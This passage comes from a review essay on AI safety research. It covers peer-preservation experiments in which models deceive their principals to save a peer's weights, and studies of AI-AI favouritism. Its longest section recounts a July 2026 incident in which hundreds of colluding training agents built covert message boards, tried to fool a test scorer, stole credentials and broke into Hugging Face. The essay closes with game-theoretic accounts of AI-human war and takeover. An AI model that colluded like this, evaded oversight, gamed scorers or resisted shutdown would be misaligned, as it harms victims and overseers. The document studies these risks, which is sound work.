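In these experiments, protecting an AI peer harmed the company's interests but didn't directly hurt any particular person. Potter's group made the choice harder in its follow-up. A model had to clear a server that held both its peer's weights and the files of a human partner, Sarah Chen, and the only other server had room for only one of them. Depending on the version, Chen stood to lose her research data or personal documents such as tax and visa papers. The model had an equally good history with both partners, with a trust score of 9.5 for each.

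It would be hard to argue that a model put AI systems first if it usually saved the person's files. If it usually saved the peer, its motive would be less clear, because Chen stands to lose only files, while the peer stands to lose its only known copy. Most people would rescue a colleague from a fire before another colleague's tax papers. A model that regarded deletion as something like death could choose the peer without valuing AI above people, though it would be making a moral judgement that its principals had not asked it to make.

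Some models avoided the choice by moving other company files out of the way to make room for both, so the researchers added a version of the test that made this harder. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer records that the company needed to keep. These runs suggest another risk of leniency, which is that a system that tries to spare everyone it knows may harm people it has never dealt with, in this case the company's customers.

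The follow-up also varied parts of the set-up that might have produced the original results. In some runs, the researchers gave explicit instructions not to inflate grades or move files. In others, they replaced the trust games with chats about the weather, travel and astronomy, or gave the peer the name of another company's model. They also tried leaving out a general instruction that told the agent to keep working and said it didn't need permission, since that instruction could encourage a model to take liberties it would otherwise avoid.

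Another comparison tests whether models protect anything that looks valuable. The researchers told models that the company no longer needed the files on a server, which held either the peer's weights or a large customer database. If a model saved the database as often as the weights, it would be showing a general reluctance to delete files, and saving the peer would be little evidence of loyalty.

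### Regard for the same family

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied newer models in settings that involved more than shutdown. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for another's own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm it. They measured it in five models across seven settings, such as supervising an agent that expressed distress or designing an experiment on other models.

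Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most regard, followed by Kimi K3. Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support the distressed agent and to build protections into its experiments, such as a way for the other models to leave. It showed more regard when the other model was larger, when that model expressed more distress, and when helping interfered less with its own other options.

None of this is misconduct in itself, and consideration between agents could help them work together. But Cassel and colleagues point out that it could also make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate with each other. They found that Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models in their own family than for other models.

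The finding about families is consistent with the experiment with human employees, since a model might treat people about as well as it treats AI systems in general and still favour models from its own family. For a company choosing a monitor, this favouritism may matter more. Many companies run several copies of one model, which already tend to miss the same problems. If the copies also favour one another, a monitor from a different developer is worth some extra expense.

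### A taste for machine-written text

A defending AI could also favour other AI systems without caring what happened to them. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked models to choose between items described by people and items described by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, including consumer products and academic papers. The models mostly favoured the items with AI-written descriptions.

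Machine-written text might be better, so the study also compared the models' choices with people's. If people chose the machine's description of a product 60% of the time and a model chose it 80% of the time, quality as people judge it could explain the 60% but not the other 20 points. This comparison is reasonable for product descriptions, which are meant to appeal to human buyers. It works less well for academic papers, where the version readers like best may not be the most accurate.

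Laurito and colleagues worry mainly about economic effects. If AI agents choose suppliers, job applicants or research proposals, people who write for themselves may lose out to AI systems and to people who use them. The same bias could mislead an AI that is defending people. Suppose an employee complains that an agent has altered her records, and the agent sends a fluent denial. An AI monitor that prefers the agent's style may believe the denial, even if it has no sympathy for the agent and doesn't know that an AI wrote the message.

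*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the study's data and found no detectable preference among models for text they had written themselves. The models seem to share a taste instead.

This is reassuring about loyalty but makes the bias harder to correct. If each model preferred its own text, a company could have one developer's model judge another developer's agents. Because the models share a preference, the judge would lean the same way. The company could instead have a program rewrite both the complaint and the denial in the same plain style before any model judged them, although the rewriting might lose important details. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also very old for this field, so the size of the bias may have changed.

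### What a staged test can show

A model trained on thousands of stories may treat the OpenBrain scenario as another one. The company is fictional, its documents describe a peer's shutdown, and a memory file describes a trusted friend, who in fiction usually matters to the plot. The model may protect its peer because that is how such stories usually go. The large effect of a peer on self-protection could have a similar cause, since resistance fits the story better when there is a peer.

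Critics have also suggested that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation, according to AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*. The article quotes Yujin Potter's reply: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." The paper itself lists role-play, patterns in the training data and an overextended idea of harm as possible explanations, alongside a real motive. Cassel and colleagues likewise say that they measure only *apparent* regard.

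To make the scenarios more realistic, Potter's group ran some of them in the software that companies use for real agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied its peer's weights. The weights file was fake, because a real model's weights would have been too large to use. In 16 runs, agents inspected the file and found that it was almost entirely zeros, and in two of these they also found the program that disguised its size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result.

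Recognising a test could make a model behave better or worse. Suppose two models each recognise 80% of tests. One misbehaves in half of the tests it recognises, because it is playing along with the story, and never misbehaves otherwise. The other always misbehaves unless it recognises a test.

| | Misconduct in recognised tests | Misconduct in other tests | Rate researchers would measure | Rate in real use |
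|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that plays along | 50% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Model that hides | 0% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

The second model looks safer but is far more dangerous. The table's figures hold only if neither model ever mistakes real use for a test, but Mythos 5 made that mistake about real people in July. If the first model took real work for a test one time in ten, it would misbehave in 5% of its real work. So a model that is only role-playing can still do harm, because a company would suffer the same loss whether or not its AI monitor thought it was acting in a story.

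Small changes in the wording or placement of instructions also affect the results. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a simple task. Their behaviour depended on how strongly and clearly they were told to allow shutdown, and on where that instruction appeared. To the authors' surprise, models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers set general rules, than in the user's message.

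The rate of misbehavior in one staged test is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would misbehave elsewhere. The experiments are better evidence that a behavior is possible. They show that a model can deceive its principals to protect another system even when the prompt doesn't stress any goal, unlike the prompts in the self-preservation tests that Google DeepMind examined. A company that assumed its monitors would be neutral has good reason to test them.

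The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a defender would side with a hostile superintelligence. In most of the scenarios, the peer had only done poor work or was on an old server. One version attributed "harmful" outputs to the peer, but these were stand-ins related to the colour red. A model that saves a harmless model from deletion might still stop one that was attacking a hospital, since an overextended rule against harm would give it a reason to, but nobody has shown that it would. Cassel and colleagues note that it is unclear whether regard for one another explains why agents cooperated in July's attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had staged as a test of loyalty.

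## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could hack. It gave each agent its own task and meant to keep them all apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a real company, together. The agents had no trusted friend to protect, and nobody had threatened to shut any of them down.

The attack is the hardest test so far of whether AI systems defer to people, because the agents knew they were going beyond their instructions. It also tested whether AI can help people defend themselves, since Hugging Face used AI to work out what had happened.

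Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

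### From a note to an attack

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert also found the board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the store holding the messages so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI replaced it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

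It then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task identifies a flaw in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. On 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

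The agents soon worked out how to produce the right code for any task without doing the task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, though OpenAI had not installed one.

They turned to Hugging Face because it hosted data from similar tests, which they hoped would reveal how the scorer worked.

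| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July | A second agent with PHASEONE10841's task, and more computing time left, takes over its notes and begins to organise the others |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online and posts them |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds drop other projects to join in |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack |
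| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI detects agents attacking the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and begins to contain them |

By 13 July, the agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had taken and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

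### How the agents recruited one another

Most agents used the board willingly. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning when it found the messages. The agents set up teams in which one agent was responsible for each job and others could call for a pause or a veto. These checks didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

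The agent that had taken over PHASEONE10841's notes sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent.

Some of this work could make the agent doing it fail its own task. For example, an agent might deliberately crash the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If the easier version didn't appear, the agent would almost certainly fail. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing time left and pressed them to volunteer.

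Agents that had already seen the code for their task were easier to recruit. They called this being "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would now fail them whatever they did. One agent promised to run the experiment, then tried to put it off. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent weighed its wish to use its remaining time against fairness to the others, and seems to have decided to keep its promise.

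Suppose an experiment would ruin one agent's run but raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 others. If the agent has a 20% chance of passing, the experiment would lower its expected number of passes by 0.2 and raise the others' combined total by 3. The agent would refuse if it cared only about its own score and agree if it cared about every score equally. But if it thinks it has no chance of passing, even slight concern for the others is enough to make it agree. So when poisoned agents sacrifice their runs, that is only weak evidence that they are devoted to the group.

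A few cases are harder to explain this way. One poisoned agent still had a lot of computing time left and worried about throwing away its chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". A less generous agent had invented an experiment to learn about the scorer, which several others then tried at their own risk. When its turn came, it decided the risk to its task was too great and removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

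### Who refused, and whether any told a human

Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined it, so at most 53 stayed out. Nobody has established why. Some may have objected, and others may have been busy or about to finish.

Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused outright to take part, after it saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face. A second agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. Many others noticed that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

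In one case an ethical objection did stop an agent. The agent could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The veto apparently came from the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone to use.

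The agent that wanted to send the email was deferring to the message board rather than to OpenAI. Once agents take instructions from each other, their willingness to defer no longer protects the people who are supposed to be in charge.

Wijk and colleagues also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human. They found that three to six agents (under 0.5%) considered it and none did it. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, others saw no way to do it, and one noted that there was no user to tell. One raised an alarm about an exposed key, but posted it on the message board.

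The agents had no obvious channel for reporting trouble to a person, but that is a poor excuse, because they had found several unplanned ways to reach each other and none of them looked for a way to reach a person. OpenAI could easily give future agents a button for reporting trouble, but a button alone might not change much, since so few of these agents considered telling anyone.

### Loyalty, a shared task or similar models

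The agents may have cooperated because they were loyal to other AI systems, because they all had the same problem, or because copies of similar models tend to reach the same conclusions. All three could be partly true, but they have different implications for a defending AI. A defender that was loyal to other AI systems might change sides even if it had nothing to gain.

The agents wrote as if they cared about each other. They talked of "peers" and the "collective", shared discoveries that were no use to them, and rarely left the hard work to others. But among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, helping the group was the least common reason for joining (an agent could have several).

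| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain credentials or computers the group could use | 66 |
| To see what turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

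An AI model sorted these reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. It classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Agents with either motive were trying to pass the test.

OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks also suggest that a shared problem, rather than loyalty, drew the agents together. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Yet those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. If loyalty had drawn the agents together, those with solvable tasks should have turned up much more often.

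The agents' similarity probably made it easier for them to cooperate. About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Agents understood messages that were too terse for an outsider to follow, and two agents independently invented a personal mailbox within hours of each other. But the agents didn't all make the same decisions, as the refusals and the last-minute withdrawal show. They also quarrelled over shared equipment. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

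A shared problem explains why agents joined, and their similarity helps explain how they organised so fast, but neither fully explains why an agent with something to lose would risk its run for the others. Training may explain this. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. It later found that some agents had improvised their own channels during training, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing rose sharply. An agent that has learned that it benefits from helping other agents may keep helping them even when it doesn't benefit.

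The transcripts therefore contain little sign of a preference for AI over people. They can't rule one out, because no person was on the board asking for help, so the attack had no equivalent of the human employee in the peer-preservation experiments. The attack is good evidence that copies of a model can collude without agreeing on a plan in advance. It doesn't show whether rival models with different goals would, because no other company's model took part.

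### What six days could not settle

OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period up to 13 July, and excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, and let them quote only thirty extracts of the agents' reasoning.

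Their understanding changed a great deal as they received more data. They started with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the second visit, but those turned out to cover only around 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The final set of about 1,300 covered over 90% of the activity on the board. They still don't know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, or whether the agents would have managed to cheat if they had kept going.

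Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had disguised a malicious change as a harmless test, and the agent summarising it did not make clear that this was deceptive.

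The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. They worried that reading about agents that colluded might prompt it to collude too. They had asked one set of AI systems to report on another, and could check only a small part of the answer. But they say the investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI.

### AI on the defending side

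Bomey and Sabin reported that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model because American models' safeguards blocked the company's analysis of the attack. Requests to investigate an attack can look much like requests to carry one out. The attackers worked under fewer restrictions than Hugging Face did, because OpenAI had switched off its own cyber filters for the test.

Wijk and colleagues met the same kind of filter when they began studying the transcripts. OpenAI removed it for them, which they call crucial. Hugging Face had no such arrangement during the attack. Developers could prepare for another attack by approving likely victims in advance, but attackers would want to steal the approved accounts. A company that keeps a less restricted model ready doesn't need anyone's permission, though attackers can use such a model too.

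People did most of the work of stopping the attack. Hugging Face's staff cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, and some agents barely resisted. One that had lost its access guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. OpenAI took another week to find out that its agents were involved. During that time, other agents broke further into OpenAI's network, and some reused keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

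Ordinary measures worked once people knew what to stop, which is some evidence against premise 2. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the agents had already stopped for unknown reasons, and all of them were far less capable than a superintelligence would be.

OpenAI says AI could have ended the incident sooner. It now has AI systems that read agents' reasoning and call staff when they find something alarming, and it says these would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. In early experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI designed or tested these defences knowing what had gone wrong, so they should do well on this case. They may do worse against agents that try to hide from people, because in July the agents mainly tried to deceive the scorer and were very open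 about it in their reasoning.

### A warning or an accident

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky used, wrote her own account of the attack, which was much more alarming than the joint report. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent altering a test to make it pass. Compared with that, she felt the July attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

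Cotra thinks that another jump of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. She also fears people may not get another warning this clear, because later agents could hide better and companies could play down what they find.

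"More than halfway" is a judgement about how serious the attack was, not a probability. Her forecast also requires a change in the agents' goals. In July their goal was to pass a test, but a hidden operation would have to continue after the test ended. There were some steps in that direction. PHASEONE10841 handed its work to a successor, and 66 of the 100 agents in the table aimed to get credentials or computers for general use. Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals predicts this, even for a goal as modest as passing a test.

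A milder view is that the attack was ordinary cheating on a very large scale. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led agents astray. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that its customers use, their tendency to break into other systems during the test fell by more than 99%.

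The best evidence for the milder view is that the agents' behavior showed little self-interest. Many risked their own runs, which we would not expect of systems bent on survival, although Bostrom points out that software that exists in many copies may put little weight on preserving any one of them. The agents seldom tried to deceive people, and they would have had no reason to attack anyone if they had known how OpenAI scored the test.

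This is convincing about the agents' motives, but less convincing as evidence that the events were rare. The notes began in May, in ordinary training tasks unrelated to hacking, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself blames a failure of alignment as much as one of security. Developers can't easily avoid impossible tasks either, since OpenAI says that at the scale of its training it is difficult to make sure every problem can be solved as intended. Wijk and colleagues say that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards.

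## Whether deterrence, trade or law could keep the peace

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in because they thought it would help them pass a test, not because they had anything against the company. A superintelligence with goals of its own might likewise attack people only if it gained by it. If it would lose more than it gained by attacking, it might leave people alone, or even help them, without deferring to them or caring about them.

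People would then have less need of a defender they could trust, because they would only have to make peace more attractive than war.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a theory that political scientists use to explain wars between states. The theory, which owes a lot to James Fearon, is that war destroys things both sides want, so there is usually a way to divide them that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon also doubts that a superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

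Suppose people and a group of AI systems both want the same unit of resources. Each side has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the unit and leave the rest to the winner. Each side can therefore expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the unit by fighting, and both would do better with any split that gave each more than 0.4. An even split would give each side 0.5, so the AI systems would have reason to accept it even if they didn't like people.

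States still go to war, and Goldstein thinks some of the usual causes would be especially strong between people and AI. One is disagreement about who would win. If people put their chance of winning at 90%, they will want at least 0.72 of the unit. If the AI systems put theirs at 60%, they will want at least 0.48. Together, the two sides would want at least 1.2 units when only one is available.

This kind of disagreement is likely because people and AI have never fought a war, and a score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. Either side might also bluff. Goldstein expects many people to take victory for granted because they assume that AI will always be an obedient tool. Better tests would help, but an AI system might hide a new weapon to stop people preparing for it.

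### When one side is getting stronger

Two sides that agree about the odds of winning a war can still fail to make a deal if one of them will soon be much stronger. Suppose one unit of resources is at stake each year for four years, and the winner of a war keeps everything from then on. People could win a war now with probability 0.3, and would lose 0.15 units by fighting, whether or not they won. By next year, AI will have improved so much that their chance of winning would be only 0.05, with the same loss from fighting.

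- Fighting now is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.15 = 1.05 units to people.
- Fighting next year would be worth 0.05 × 3 − 0.15 = 0.
- Peace is worth at most 1 unit, even if the AI lets people have everything this year.

People can't count on anything after the first year because they would gain nothing by fighting for it. So they do best to attack now, even though they will probably lose.

This is a bad result for the AI too. If the AI also loses 0.15 units by fighting, it can expect 0.7 × 4 − 0.15 = 2.65 units from a war. Suppose it could bind itself to give people 0.3 units every year. People would get 1.2 units in total and the AI would keep 2.8, so both would do better than in a war, and people would have no reason to attack. But an ordinary promise isn't enough, because the AI could break it next year and people could do nothing about it.

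Slower progress would also remove the motive to attack. If people's chance of winning a war next year were 0.2 instead of 0.05, that war would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.15 = 0.45 to them. The AI would have to leave them at least that much to prevent it, so peace could be worth up to 1.45 units to them. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and how far AI systems can improve other AI systems.

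In this example people start the war, as Israel did on a small scale when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq building nuclear weapons. An AI that expected such an attack might strike first. Some deals would also shift power, so that one side could demand more afterwards. People would gain this advantage if the AI accepted an off switch, and the AI would gain it if people let it improve itself.

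### Keeping a war limited

Both sides might want to limit a war once it began. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore expects to do better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too.

States can reach that level of confidence by observing limits that are obvious and apply to both sides, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. But AI systems might have no civilians whom people could agree to spare in exchange for the safety of human civilians, and the data centres they run on may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica. He also adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a list of the retaliation each attack would bring. The list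 might match each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if the city were attacked.

Goldstein applies his argument only to AI about as powerful as people, since people don't negotiate with an anthill before stepping on it. Suppose a superintelligence had a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy 0.1% of the resources at stake. Fighting would be worth about 99.8% of those resources to it, so it would give up at most about 0.2% for peace. People might live comfortably on 0.2% of the solar system, but the most the AI would offer would shrink towards nothing as its advantage grew.

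Deterrence therefore works best before AI becomes superintelligent. But if AI is improving quickly at that stage, people also have the strongest reason to attack before it is too late.

### Giving AI systems legal rights

People often use contracts to make binding promises to strangers. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving human-level AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They argue that without such rights, people and misaligned AI would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable or destroy the other. They would grant these rights to protect people rather than for the welfare of AI.

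They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would make little difference. It might protect an AI system from cruelty, but it wouldn't give the system anything to gain from working with people. By contrast, a system with customers and savings would have something to lose in a war.

Suppose trade with people is worth 2 units a year to an AI system, and a surprise attack would gain it 10 units but end the trade. If the system values future years as much as this one, it gains more by keeping the peace when it expects more than five more years of trade. If it expects machines to replace its human suppliers in three years, the remaining trade is worth only 6 units, and it gains more by attacking.

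An informer with the right to make contracts would also have more reason to believe a promise of a reward for exposing an AI plot, because the informer could sue if the reward wasn't paid.

A contract is binding only if a court can enforce it. A misaligned system might obey the law for years while it gathered wealth, then stop once no court could punish it. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. They would own half of all wealth in about 20 years. Peaceful trade would have shifted power to them, and that shift would make war more likely.

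Goldstein also suggests making AI systems citizens of democracies, since democracies rarely fight one another. Citizenship might give AI systems a stake in existing countries, but one that can make a million copies of itself could soon outvote everyone else.

### When nobody can enforce the law

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks what would happen if people gradually lost their means of protection. Thompson imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips and which gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, so it can either buy or steal it.

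At first, governments can still punish theft, for instance by cutting off the AI's electricity. The threat works if people would lose less by carrying it out than by letting the theft go. If they would lose 10 units from a theft and 4 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys its zinc. But they would let a theft of 3 units go, so the AI could take a lot in small amounts. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because preventing all of it would be too expensive.

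Suppose the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes too much, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. For example, it might be able to steal 100 units this year but only 20 a year after that, because people would move production. If it took 60 units every year instead, they would stay. By taking less, it gives up 40 units now and gains 40 in every later year. Taking less is worthwhile if the AI values a unit next year at least half as much as a unit today. But the rivals might agree not to compete for people, in which case moving wouldn't help.

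An AI with no rivals might still leave people some of what they have, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. The economist Mancur Olson used similar reasoning to explain why a secure ruler taxes his subjects instead of robbing them. If heavy theft reduced output, the figures in the last example would apply here too. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to choose taxes because software has no natural lifespan.

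Thompson therefore warns that training AI to care only about the near future could backfire. Some researchers hope this would make AI less likely to resist shutdown, but it might also make a powerful system more likely to take everything at once. Thompson applies the warning to Thornley's proposal too, but it fits poorly there, because Thornley's agents will invest now to gain more later if they might still be running then.

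Thompson accepts that even a patient AI might enslave people, but argues that it would provide them with food, healthcare and education if these increased their output.

Thompson bases his bleakest case on a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. In this case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it doesn't care whether people keep producing. People could respond by making only as much zinc as they need for themselves, and the AI would then have to pay in advance to get more. If trade is worth 10 units to the AI and ignoring people is worth 8, it will pay in advance as long as waiting for delivery reduces the value of the trade by no more than 20%.

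In this case, Thompson's AI can only steal from people, trade with them or ignore them. A real superintelligence could instead threaten them until they worked. People would also have to keep their agreement not to produce a surplus, and anyone hungry or frightened would have a reason to break it.

### When people have nothing to sell

Once people can no longer punish the AI, Thompson's argument depends on the AI wanting what they produce. He argues that it would still want their zinc even if it could make zinc more efficiently, because its time would be better spent on harder work. Similarly, a surgeon may employ a typist who types more slowly than the surgeon does.

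But people also use land and energy that the AI may want. Suppose a worker produces 10 units of zinc a day, of which the AI takes 6. With the same land and energy, a robot could produce 30. Replacing the worker would gain the AI an extra 24 units a day, so if the robot takes 240 units to build, the AI would recover them in ten days. In Thompson's model, the AI's patience protects people while they are the best available producers, but once robots are better, a patient AI has more reason to invest in replacing them.

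Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them in other ways, such as through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could pay with if they have nothing it wants.

In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Brennan-Marquez is more hopeful that people would stay useful. He imagines clever bees in 10,000 BC who worry that humans will one day wipe them out. Humans could do so, but the bees overestimate the danger because they don't know how useful they are as pollinators.

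Brennan-Marquez also thinks powerful AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, much as people mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Greater ability would make it easier for AI to kill people, but also to work with them. An AI that wanted a rare orchid, for instance, might hire people to find it rather than build an army of robots.

The parable is less comforting if someone invents a cheaper way to pollinate crops. Bees would then depend on people's affection, and people might likewise depend on an AI's affection once it had robots to find its orchids. Being ignored can also be dangerous. Brennan-Marquez accepts that people have done great harm to rainforest species they had no particular interest in. Plankton are safer partly because few people want to build in the water where plankton live, whereas people occupy land and use electricity that an AI might want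 for data centres.

### Making people part of what an AI values

An AI that needed nothing from people might still side with them if it saw their welfare as part of its own. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that an AI should care about others according to how much of its identity they carry. Private memories would count for much more than knowledge of English, which millions of other systems share.

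For example, suppose 10% of an AI's identity consists of memories that it shares only with one user. In a simplified version of Hendrycks's formula, the AI and the user split the credit for those memories equally, so the AI gives her welfare a weight of 5%. If two more running copies of the AI hold the same memories, the four split the credit equally and her weight falls to 2.5%.

This gives the AI a reason to protect someone who has nothing to sell, but the reason is weak and covers few people. An AI that had worked with one family for years might protect them and still care very little about their neighbours. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable systems will come to care in roughly this way, but nobody can yet test the prediction on a superintelligence.

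### Whether helpful AI would spread

In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler guessed that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model. In the model, some families of AI systems produce more copies than others, so their behavior spreads without the systems planning or bargaining.

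In the model, a system can put all its resources into copying itself or spend some on helping people, which slows its growth. Occasionally a breakdown hits a whole family of copies at once, perhaps because they share the same software, and people then choose which systems to restore. If they mostly restore the helpful ones, a single breakdown could wipe out a family that never helps, even though it grows faster in normal times.

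Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, and there is a 2% chance of a breakdown in each cycle of training and use. The table shows what share of actions would be helpful in the family that grows fastest over the long run. Accuracy of 95% means people restore 95% of helpful systems and 5% of selfish ones. The columns compare how well a family can repair itself with how well people can repair it.

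| People's accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair 10% as good as human help | Self-repair 20% as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AI stops being helpful long before it can repair itself as well as people can. A superintelligence could probably repair itself better than people could, so threatening to withhold repairs would achieve little. It is also hard to keep judging accurately which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and people who don't check still benefit when others do.

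People may not survive even if AI is somewhat helpful. If a helpful action does as much good as a selfish one does harm, nearly half of all actions may have to be helpful once AI systems vastly outnumber people. None of the figures in the table is close to that. But in the model, AI that can't repair itself at all doesn't drive people to extinction, because it declines along with the people who repair it. If AI can outgrow people without their help and isn't helpful enough, the human population eventually falls to zero.

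Chance can decide the outcome in intermediate cases. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when the AI broke down. In 52% of them, the AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one such run, five breakdowns in the first generation slowed the AI's growth and gave people time to multiply and get better at repairing it. In another, with only one early breakdown, the AI grew faster and people declined towards extinction.

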